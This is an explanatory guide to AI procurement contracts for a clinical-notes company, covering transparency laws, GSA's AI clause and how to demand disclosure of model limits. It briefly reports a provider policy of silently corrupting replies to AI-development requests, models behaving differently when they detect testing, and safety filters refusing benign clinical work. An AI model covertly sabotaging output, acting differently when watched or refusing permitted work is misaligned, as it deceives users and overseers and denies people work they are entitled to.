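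### Reports to the public in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

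Large developers must also disclose summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks, including the thresholds they use to judge when a model's capabilities become dangerous. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

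SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly, to cover risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model that regularly omits allergies from clinical notes would endanger patients but fall well short of that definition. NoteCo can use the report to check the model's intended uses and answer hospitals' questions about safety testing, but it shouldn't expect figures on medical accuracy.

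SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A buyer can report a missing or false document to the attorney general but can't use SB 53 to recover its own losses.

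New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, buyers cannot sue under the Act themselves.

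### The proposed federal law

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, would require providers to disclose more of the information buyers want. Representative Don Beyer introduced it on 26 March 2026 with support from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB8094* (2026) shows that it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day and, as of late August, had not advanced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

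The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write rules within a year of enactment, which would apply 90 days later. Developers would have to disclose a model's foreseen limitations, its version and release date, and an overview of past edits to it. They would also have to report how it performs on standard tests, including the precautions it takes with medical questions. The bill allows redactions for security or to comply with federal law but has no separate exception for trade secrets.

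The FTC would enforce these rules, so the bill wouldn't give buyers a contractual claim. The bill's list is still a good source for a buyer's own request, because it includes "past edits" and test performance, which are missing from both the EU's minimum list and California's basic report.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that the AI industry has asked for a single federal standard to replace differing state rules, and describes a White House plan to override state laws. A buyer that relies on a California report therefore has some reason to require the same information by contract.

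### Rules that make the buyer ask

Some laws regulate the buyer instead of the model provider, so the buyer must obtain certain terms or find another supplier. This requirement can give a small company bargaining power that its spending would not. Public bodies have their own purchasing clauses for this purpose.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 30 lists what their contracts for digital services must contain, and access to a model over an API will normally count as such a service. Every contract needs a full description of the service, service levels, help with incidents, and termination rights with minimum notice periods. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include precise performance targets, rights of inspection and audit, and a transition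 period for leaving the provider.

For critical or important functions, DORA also requires the supplier to report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. This duty could cover model changes, but if the contract measures only uptime, the supplier does not have to report a change that only makes the model's answers worse. An insurer that uses a model to read claims therefore also needs the contract to set an accuracy target on a named test.

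American banks work from supervisory guidance, which is less strict than legislation. The 2023 interagency guidance on third-party relationships advises banks to negotiate performance measures, access to information, audit rights and notice of significant changes at the supplier. Under the guidance, a bank that lacks the bargaining power to get these terms should understand the resulting risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and consider other suppliers or joint negotiation with other banks. A model provider can therefore refuse a term without making the contract unlawful, but the bank has to be able to justify signing.

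The 2011 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency covers models that banks buy. It says vendors should supply test results, state a model's limitations and show where its use might be problematic. This wording suits a request to an AI provider well, but a bank should check whether its supervisor currently applies the guidance to generative models before presenting it as a requirement.

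Medical-device makers have an especially direct reason to ask for notice of changes. Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has incorporated the standard ISO 13485 into its quality rules. Where applicable, the standard calls for a written agreement that a supplier will notify the manufacturer before making changes that affect whether the purchased product meets its specification. The manufacturer can then assess whether the change needs further testing or FDA clearance. The FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new application. An unannounced update from a model provider is unlikely to fit such a plan, because the manufacturer has to describe and test the changes the plan covers.

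NoteCo's software probably isn't a medical device while it only drafts a record for a clinician to correct. If NoteCo added a feature that recommended doses, the software could become one, and NoteCo would then need a notice term that its current provider might refuse. NoteCo should ask for the term before it builds the feature.

### Who can act on a breach

| Rule | Who receives the information | Who can act if it is missing or wrong |
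|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Companies that build on the model | The Commission, including after a complaint; possibly a court under national law |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The Commission |
| AI Act, Article 25(4), from December 2027 | Makers of high-risk systems | The maker, under its written agreement |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | California's attorney general |
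| RAISE framework, from January 2027 | The public | New York's attorney general |
| DORA, Article 30 | The financial firm | The firm, under its contract |

A buyer can readily bring its own claim only in the two rows where the law requires a written contract. Article 53(1)(b) gives the buyer the next strongest position, because it entitles the buyer to ask for information, but the Commission decides whether to enforce it. If a public report was false, the buyer might have a claim for misrepresentation under general law. It would have to prove that it relied on the report, and the provider would probably invoke the clause in its terms that excludes statements made outside the contract.

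### Making a disclosure part of the contract

A buyer can deal with this by incorporating the disclosures by reference, which means that the contract names documents and gives them contractual effect without repeating them. NoteCo could propose this clause for its order form:

> (1) "Statutory Disclosure" means any document about a model covered by this order that a law, or a code of practice the Provider has signed, requires the Provider to publish or to give to companies that integrate the model. It includes documentation under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act and transparency reports under California's SB 53. (2) The Provider will give the Buyer the current Statutory Disclosures when the parties sign this order, and any new or revised version within five business days of issuing it. (3) The Provider warrants that each Statutory Disclosure was accurate and not misleading in all material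 respects on its date. If the Provider learns that this was not so, it will send the Buyer a correction within five business days. (4) The Buyer may share Statutory Disclosures with its regulators, and with customers that agree to keep them confidential. (5) If the Provider breaches this clause and does not remedy the breach within fifteen days of notice, the Buyer may end this order without paying any unused minimum commitment. (6) This clause prevails over the Provider's standard terms and policies. It continues to apply, for the same categories of information, even if a law named in it is delayed, repealed or overridden.

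The warranty in paragraph 3 lets NoteCo act on a false statement without waiting for a public authority. Paragraph 2 gives NoteCo dated copies, so the provider can't weaken the promise by editing a web page. NoteCo could also use the European documentation for its American business, which Article 53 wasn't written to protect. Paragraph 4 would let NoteCo answer its hospitals' questions.

Paragraph 6 protects the buyer from changes in the law. The EU published its postponement of the high-risk duties on 24 July 2026, nine days before many of them were due to apply. A company that had planned to rely on Article 25(4) that August would have had only the terms already in its contract.

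The provider has a fair objection to the warranty. It writes these documents for regulators and the general public, and if every sentence could lead to a claim from thousands of customers, its lawyers would cut the documents to the legal minimum. The words "in all material respects" and the limited right to leave in paragraph 5 partly address this. NoteCo could also agree that termination is its only remedy for an honest mistake. If the provider still refuses, NoteCo should give up paragraph 3 before paragraph 2, because sending a customer existing documents takes the provider almost no work.

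## Clauses written by public buyers

NoteCo could collect every document the law entitles it to and still get no warning before its model changes, and it would have no right to keep using the old model while it tested the new one. Governments have drafted contract terms on these points for their own purchasing. A private buyer can use these terms as drafts for its own contract and read suppliers' objections to them.

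The most useful draft is clause 552.239-7001 from GSA, the US purchasing agency that approved OpenAI's federal agreement. GSA published the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It published a second version on 17 June and invited comments on it until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

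GSA then issued a final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its usual purchasing regulations without first making a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and have had to include it in new contracts since 19 October. The formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

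### The March and June drafts

The March draft covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and required much more than disclosure. It gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose, prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the provider's own policies, and banned foreign AI components. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that industry criticised the draft immediately. In June, GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals. It also allowed incidental foreign components that create no risk of foreign control.

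The terms on disclosure and model changes survived with fewer alterations.

| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a large language model processes government data; exempts common commercial products and incidental uses |
| Disclosure of models | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All language models used or made available, within 120 days of starting work if the contract sets no date |
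| Documentation | Existing commercial documents on request, including known limitations and performance metrics | Similar list, but no duty to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets |
| Notice before a change | 30 days before materially changing the disclosed systems or a service provider | 30 days before any planned material change, including a change of model |
| Notice of deterioration | Within seven days of identifying it | Same, with more flexibility for unplanned changes and emergencies |
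| Access to a new model alongside the old | Reasonable effort: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Reasonable efforts |
| Performance | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and neutral; government runs its own tests | Contractor must "ensure" truthfulness and neutrality; government runs its own tests |
| Termination for bias or untruthfulness | Contractor pays reasonable decommissioning costs | Only after written notice and a failure to remedy; contracting officer sets a cap on costs |
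| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every service provider | Separate flow-down clauses for four supplier roles |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the trade secret exemption was one of industry's main gains in June. A private buyer could accept most of it. NoteCo doesn't need a model's weights to learn how often the model misreads a dose. But a provider might argue that its unpublished test results are trade secrets too. If NoteCo copies the exemption, it should name source code and weights as exempt, and state that the provider will share known limitations and test results in confidence.

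Giving suppliers a chance to fix a problem is also reasonable, but the June draft set no minimum period for doing so. A supplier could lose the contract within days of receiving notice. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, warned that contractors would raise their prices to cover that risk. A fixed period would do the buyer little harm as long as the buyer could stop using the model in the meantime.

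### Testing a new model while the old one still runs

GSA's March text requires contractors only to "use reasonable effort" to provide 30 days of parallel access for major versions and 15 days for minor ones. A contractor that tried and failed, perhaps because the model's developer had already set a retirement date, might not be in breach.

Other details of the March wording are also worth copying. The contractor must provide the new model's documentation along with access, and the evaluation period must come before the contractor discontinues or replaces the old model. Otherwise, a provider could offer 30 days with the new model after removing the old one, and the buyer would have nothing to compare it with.

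The draft doesn't define major and minor versions, and providers choose their own version numbers. A provider could therefore retrain a model thoroughly, call the result a minor version and give only 15 days' notice. In that time, NoteCo's clinicians could grade about half of their 400 test notes. Thirty days would be long enough to grade all of them, but not to then give hospitals the notice that NoteCo owes them.

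The March draft also let the parties revise the change terms in individual orders. An agency could have asked for 60 days, and a contractor with a strong bargaining position could have negotiated a shorter period. The June draft removed this option and required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

Industry objected less to the parallel-access term than to the notice terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed for companies that sell commercial products to the government, recommended that GSA also apply the parallel-access term's "reasonable efforts" standard to change notices.

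### Which changes the contractor must report

For planned changes, the June draft required contractors to give 30 days' written notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model. It defined a material change to include any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract.

The Association for Competitive Technology called that definition overbroad because any software change could affect performance. Engineers and automated tools update the many components of modern systems throughout the day, so a contractor might have to collect and report hundreds or thousands of changes. The association gave examples of small changes that had caused failures, including a mistyped command and an edit to a message shown to users. Those examples also show why a buyer worries about small changes, but a buyer that received a thousand notices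 could not tell which change would cause trouble.

A long notice period can also delay repairs. OpenAI's fix for image handling in GPT-6 Sol could clearly affect the system's performance, so a contractor under the June draft might have had to leave the bug in place for a month. The draft relaxed the timing for unplanned changes and security emergencies, but a scheduled bug fix isn't obviously either. A private buyer that copies the 30-day period should let the provider correct errors sooner and report the correction the same day.

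Both drafts required the contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made outputs less accurate. The notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it and any new limitations.

This duty has a gap, because the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that never tests the model after an update may never have anything to report. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted to limit the duty further, to what a contractor knows or could reasonably discover from information the developer has disclosed. That limit is fair for a reseller but would make little sense for a developer, which decides what to disclose.

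### Documents and tests

Under the documentation term, the government asks for "existing commercial documentation", including system cards, known biases and limitations, concerns about truthfulness, performance metrics and testing methods. In return, it must keep confidential documents confidential unless the law requires otherwise.

The word "existing" makes the term easier for a provider to accept but limits what the buyer gets, because the provider has to send only what it already has. If a provider has never tested its model on handwritten prescriptions, NoteCo would receive nothing about them and would have no right to demand a test. NoteCo could still learn something by asking the provider to confirm in writing that it has no such results.

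Both drafts let the government run automated tests on the live system at any time, using its own benchmarks, and require the contractor to provide the tools to do so. Neither draft sets an accuracy target. The government can keep the tests secret, which prevents a supplier from tuning its model to pass them. The Association for Competitive Technology objected that companies couldn't then tell whether their models were performing as the government expected. It proposed that the government give a general description of the tests when it signs the contract and not change that description later.

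That compromise would suit NoteCo. It could describe its test in the order form as 400 past consultations that clinicians grade for wrong doses and missing allergies, and keep the consultations private. NoteCo can already run the test through the API without special permission, but the standard terms set no consequence if the model does badly.

GSA's own performance standard is a poor one to copy. The June draft required a model to be truthful and forbade it to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". The Coalition replied that no available language model can guarantee accurate output, and that the neutrality terms had no objective test. A private buyer can avoid this dispute by using a standard it can measure, such as the number of wrong doses.

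### Promises that depend on another company

Many companies that sell AI to the government don't develop the models. The March draft made these contractors responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The June draft divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and required the contractor to pass on a separate flow-down clause to each group. A contractor could show that it had been careful either by passing on these terms or by getting a signed statement that the supplier had met the requirements.

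The Coalition argued that neither route would work because the major model providers use non-negotiable standard terms and don't sign compliance statements for individual customers. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, said contractors have no way to "flow up" requirements to developers. It wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers. The contractors' association PSC (2026) said a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the seller.

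These groups have an interest in lighter duties for their members, but their description of the market closely matches the standard terms. GSA can make its clause override the contractor's terms with the government, but it can't change the contractor's separate agreement with a model developer. If that agreement lets the developer change the model without notice, the contractor can't guarantee the notice it has promised the government.

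The Coalition suggested that GSA either accept documents that developers already publish, such as security certifications, or negotiate directly with the frontier companies and give contractors a list of approved models. Few private buyers could negotiate with those companies alone, although a hospital group or an industry association might negotiate one set of terms for its members.

### What changed in the final clause

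GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and accepted several of the objections. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including chatbots, agents, and document and productivity tools. It doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI. GSA also dropped the four supplier roles. The terms now pass down to subcontractors that handle government data, much as the chipmaker Nvidia had proposed.

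The contractor must use "best efforts" when it vets those subcontractors and must report material violations within 72 hours. The June draft had required a report of any known breach, however small. GSA also replaced the duty to "ensure" truthfulness with a duty to use "reasonable efforts", and it capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

Contractors must still report deterioration within seven days, but the duty now applies to a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or degrades performance. A contractor can therefore decide not to report a change because it considers either the change or its effect too small. The final clause also keeps access to successor models and the government's right to run tests. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy this combination at their next renewal,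 but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

Two of the final terms need adjusting for a private contract. The government may suspend its use of a model at any time, but the same right would be of little use to NoteCo if it still had to pay a minimum commitment during the suspension, so NoteCo should ask for the commitment to pause too. The 25% cap could be a useful opening figure for switching costs. On a one-year order worth $600,000, it would let NoteCo claim up to $150,000 for testing and moving to another model after a serious breach.

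*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, who called the final text of the clause a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

### How other public clauses compare

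Other governments' drafts differ mainly in the kind of purchase they are written for. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, have a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. The White House budget office has issued two memoranda to federal agencies, one on buying AI generally (M-25-22, April 2025) and one on language models (M-26-04, December 2025). Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes AI model clauses. The California Department of Technology has its *Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025).

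| Document | Assumed purchase | Disclosure | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | A system with a stated purpose, from an outside supplier | Technical documentation, instructions, agreed accuracy levels | Supplier updates the documents after a substantial modification |
| M-25-22 | AI systems and services generally | Agencies write terms on performance, testing and monitoring | Notice before a vendor adds new AI features |
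| M-26-04 | Language models | Usage policy, model or system card, user guidance; more where an agency needs it | Basic list includes no change notice |
| Australian clauses | Services in which the seller uses AI, or a system the seller develops | Seller discloses its use of AI and keeps records | Seller raises new uses of AI with the agency |
| Californian provisions | Contracts that involve generative AI | Quality measures for training data and outputs; state may audit | Contractor measures output quality over time |

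The EU clauses are poorly suited to contracts for access to a model that many customers share. They are written for a supplier that knows what the system is for, can agree how accurate it must be for that purpose and can document its data. A company that builds software to assess benefit claims can do this, but a provider whose model also writes advertisements and computer code can't agree an accuracy level for every customer's purpose. The light version of the clauses also assumes a defined system. The clauses leave commercial matters, such as price and liability, to the main contract.

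NoteCo may still encounter the EU clauses as a seller. A public hospital in Ireland could attach the light version to its contract with NoteCo, which would then have to document a product whose most important component it can't inspect. NoteCo should therefore read the clauses before it negotiates with its provider, and ask the provider for any required information that NoteCo couldn't produce itself.

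Australia's terms for systems that a seller develops have the same limitation. Its terms for sellers that use AI in their services are easier to adapt because they require the seller to tell the customer about its own conduct. A clinic could use similar wording to make NoteCo disclose which models it uses.

In California, the contractor must measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of the outputs and share its methods and the underlying outputs with the state. A vendor of a finished product could do this, but a model provider usually doesn't know whether a clinical note is correct. The state may also audit the quality of the training data, which a frontier provider would almost certainly refuse to let a single API customer do.

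M-26-04 comes closest to how providers sell models, because its basic list consists of documents that the large providers already produce. It implements an executive order that tells the budget office to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. A small buyer could ask for the same documents with little risk of refusal. M-25-22 adds notice before new AI features appear. That would help a company whose software vendor turns on an AI assistant without warning, but it may not cover a replacement model behind an existing feature.

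### What providers are likely to accept

GSA's final text shows what the government decided to require after hearing industry's objections, but OpenAI and Anthropic may not have agreed to it. The orders that providers sign under the clause will be better evidence of what they accept. Until then, OpenAI's federal agreement is the clearest sign of what a frontier provider will accept. Its promise not to reduce services materially without consent is in one respect stronger than GSA's notice terms.

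The drafting history gives some indication of which terms suppliers will resist. They objected most strongly to duties to guarantee truthfulness, to take responsibility for companies they don't control and to give up their own usage policies. GSA withdrew or softened each one. A private buyer with much less money to spend probably won't get them.

Confidential access to existing documents looks achievable, since industry mostly complained about having to produce documents that belong to someone else, and that objection doesn't apply to a developer's own system card. A duty to report serious deterioration after the provider discovers it also looks achievable, because the provider would still be free to change the model. Parallel access is plausible on a reasonable-efforts basis, at least for planned replacements. A fixed 30 days' notice of every material change is much less likely unless the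 contract uses a narrowly defined list of changes and exempts urgent repairs.

A provider that signs GSA's clause will need staff and procedures to send these notices and documents. That should make it cheaper to offer other customers the same terms, although OpenAI could answer that it runs a separate environment for some federal agencies. NoteCo could meet that objection by asking only for notices the provider can send to all its customers. It could also offer to accept the government's "reasonable efforts" wording on parallel access in exchange for a firm duty to report deterioration.

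## Requiring disclosure of known capability limits

GSA's clause gives the government access to documents about a model's known limitations but doesn't set a standard for how specific they must be. A provider could answer a similar request from NoteCo with "outputs may be inaccurate". That is true of every model on every task, so it wouldn't help NoteCo decide which parts of a note a clinician should check twice. A capability-limit clause therefore has to specify what a disclosure must contain.

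### From a disclaimer to a disclosure

A usable disclosure names the task, the test, the conditions, the error rate and the date. An invented example for NoteCo might read:

> On 12 October 2026, we tested your snapshot, on default settings, with 1,000 scanned referral letters handwritten in English. It misread at least one dose in 42 letters (4.2%). Most of the errors involved a decimal point.

| Element | In the example | Use to NoteCo |
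|---|---|---|
| Task | Reading doses | Identifies the affected part of its software |
| Test | 1,000 handwritten referral letters | Shows whether the letters resemble its own |
| Conditions | Scans, English, default settings | Warns that faxes or other settings may give a different rate |
| Error rate | 4.2% of letters | Allows comparison with the rate its hospitals will accept |
| Date and version | 12 October 2026, NoteCo's snapshot | Shows whether the result applies to the model it runs |

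With this information, NoteCo could display the original image beside every dose taken from a handwritten letter.

An error rate also needs a unit, such as claims or responses. The news site Aigazine, citing OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), reported that about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response contains many claims. If clinical notes contained 50 facts each, and each fact had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about a third of the notes would contain an error.

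NoteCo should ask for the error rate per note, because a clinician signs the whole note. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, a set of template contract terms by Bridge, Costales and colleagues for the Intellectual Property Owners Association, also measures errors per output. It defines the "hallucination rate" as the percentage of outputs that contain inaccurate, fabricated or unsupported claims.

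The toolkit has a separate measure for refusals, which it defines as proper requests for permitted tasks that the service declines or fails to process. NoteCo needs this measure too, because a filter that blocks a note about an overdose leaves the clinician with no draft.

Some restrictions are harder to notice than a refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would silently interfere with certain requests related to AI development, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" and reported that Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested. Although the policy wasn't aimed at clinical software, it shows why a clause should cover limits the provider imposes deliberately as well as tasks the model does badly.

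### What a system card leaves out

Suppose NoteCo used Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, is about 210 pages long and includes several unflattering results. It would partly answer some of NoteCo's questions.

| NoteCo's question | Published information | What NoteCo would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model guess? | On factual questions without sources, it abstains less often than its predecessor and gives more wrong answers | How often it guesses at an unclear dose in a transcript |
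| Will it write something false if instructed to? | It goes along more often with instructions to assert claims it knows are false, when it judges the harm to be low | Whether a template that requires every field to be filled leads to invented entries |
| Will filters block proper requests? | Some filters block benign uses, and trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5 | How often they stop an ordinary clinical note |
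| Does it work in other languages? | Output quality varies by language; results on two multilingual tests | Error rates when a patient switches languages |
| Is it good at medicine? | Results on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, two healthcare tests | How often it omits an allergy from a note |
| Can it read letters? | Results on several tests that use images | How often it misreads a handwritten dose |

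The healthcare results take up about two pages, and no heading in the capabilities chapter mentions clinical notes or handwriting. Anthropic may never have tested either, so the omission isn't evidence of concealment. NoteCo needs to know whether Anthropic tested them, and a clause can require the provider to answer "not tested" where that is true.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. For some it used Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 directly only to vetted customers. It states which version it used for each test, and NoteCo would have to check this because a result for Mythos 5.1 doesn't show how often Fable 5.1's filters would interrupt the same work.

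Providers also describe limits outside their system cards. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists ending a turn before the work is done as a behaviour developers may observe. In NoteCo's software, that could produce a note that stops before the medication list. A disclosure clause should therefore cover more than the system card. Bridge and colleagues' definition of "Model Documentation" would be sufficient, because it includes system cards, API specifications, configuration guides and anything else the provider supplies about the model's limitations.

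System cards can change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections dated two days after the card. Anthropic had printed "Mythos" instead of "Fable" in several figures, so anyone who relied on the first edition would have attributed those results to the wrong version. The dated copy that NoteCo attaches to its order form should therefore come with a duty to send corrections.

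### What the Transparency Index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time.

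The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter, so companies didn't necessarily disclose that much less, though some did withdraw previously published information. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

The index no longer scores limitations separately. Wan and colleagues merged them into "risks", where the average company satisfied 32% of the indicators.

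| Area | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Risks, including limitations | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Safeguards and guidance for companies that build on the model | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Data on how people use the model | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The three frontier providers scored full marks for guidance to companies like NoteCo, but that guidance covers matters such as responsible use and protection against attacks. They scored low on capabilities, although 12 of the 13 companies published capability results. Only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or exposure to the answers.

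The index measures whether a company publishes information, not whether a buyer could use that information for a particular task. It also covers models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, so it is better evidence of companies' disclosure habits than of what they publish about current models.

Two of the findings suggest that companies disclose more when asked. After the researchers sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which the researchers think have more reason than consumers to want this information. However, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell to 30%, from 74% the year before, according to the project's summary page, Stanford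 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### Why a provider can't know every limit

Even a provider that disclosed everything it knew couldn't give NoteCo a complete list of a model's limits, partly because performance depends on the instructions and settings. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat website, which adds safety instructions to every conversation, than it did elsewhere. NoteCo writes its own instructions, so it couldn't predict exactly what to expect from either result. More computing effort doesn't always improve performance either. According to a correction to the Fable 5 card, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, at "high" effort rather than at the maximum.

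General tests are also a poor guide to how a model will perform on a particular task. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 beat their predecessors on most of Anthropic's capability tests, yet Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than its predecessor when answering factual questions without sources. It also gave more right answers, so its net score fell only slightly. A buyer who looked only at the net score would have missed the increase in wrong answers, the change that matters most to a clinic because a confidently stated wrong dose is worse than no answer.

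Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI lists this behaviour, which it calls "evaluation awareness", as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. Those tests look for behaviour such as deception, so the finding is much weaker evidence that testing would affect a model's accuracy on medical letters. NoteCo can reduce the risk with little effort by sending its test cases through the same software, in the same format, as real consultations.

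### Choosing the scope of the duty

Since no provider knows everything about its model, a disclosure duty usually has a knowledge qualifier, which limits it to what the provider knows or ought to know. A duty based on actual knowledge is easier for a provider to accept, because it can comply by passing on what its staff have found. But as with GSA's request for "existing" documents, a provider that never tests its model on handwriting has nothing to disclose about it. The parties may also dispute whose knowledge counts in a company with thousands of employees, and the buyer will find it hard to prove what any of them knew.

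A duty based on constructive knowledge also covers what a reasonably careful provider would have known, so a provider can't avoid the duty by failing to investigate. But experts haven't agreed on what a careful provider of a general-purpose model should test. OpenAI's lawyers could not predict whether a court would expect the company to have tested its model on referral letters, so they would probably refuse the term.

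NoteCo could instead define the provider's knowledge as what named teams know, or would learn from a reasonable search of the provider's existing records. The teams should include those that evaluate the model, write its documentation and handle customers' reports of errors. The provider wouldn't have to run new tests.

The parties must also decide whether the duty to disclose ends at signing. A single disclosure is simple to administer but goes out of date quickly. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June 2026 and the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September, then announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A buyer could require a new disclosure for each version it adopts.

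The contract needs a continuing duty to disclose new information about existing model versions. If another customer discovers in March that a snapshot confuses two drug names, NoteCo wouldn't learn of it through a model-change notice, because the snapshot hasn't changed. The provider will reasonably worry about having to forward every complaint, so the contract can limit updates to problems the provider has confirmed and considers relevant to the buyer's use.

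A fixed list of questions gives the clearest results for the subjects it covers, because the provider must answer each one and an omission is obvious. NoteCo could ask about handwritten doses, similar drug names, long transcripts, omitted allergies and refusals on medical subjects, but it can only ask about problems it has thought of. An open duty to disclose all material limitations covers the rest, although the provider may interpret "material" narrowly. The two work well together if the order form describes the intended use, so that both sides have a basis for judging what is material.

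A provider will probably disclose more detail in a confidential document than in a public one, because it doesn't have to consider how competitors or journalists will read it. Public documents are easier to obtain and share, and every customer sees the same text. NoteCo could agree to keep test results confidential, but not the existence of a danger to patients. If it learned that the model often misreads decimal points, it would have to be free to warn the clinicians who sign the notes.

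### Providers' objections

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a method for getting around a safety filter, but a provider that also uses it to justify withholding how often the model misreads a dose has a weak argument. Wan and colleagues found a similar distinction in practice. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for secrecy on other subjects, but both disclose enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to satisfy the index.

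Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because unpublished tests can reveal what a provider is working on, and a competitor could train a model to pass them. Delivering the results confidentially addresses most of this concern, as long as the provider can withhold the test questions.

Providers also point out that customers use a general-purpose model for a practically unlimited number of tasks. That would be a good objection to a duty to list every weakness, but it is much weaker against a clause that covers only one described use and the limits the provider already knows about. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers to explain limitations to companies such as NoteCo.

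Providers probably have another reason to resist disclosure, which they mention less often. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could increase a company's liability and invite lawsuits. NoteCo could again agree that ending the order is its only remedy for an honest mistake, and remind the provider that disclosing a weakness makes later complaints about it harder.

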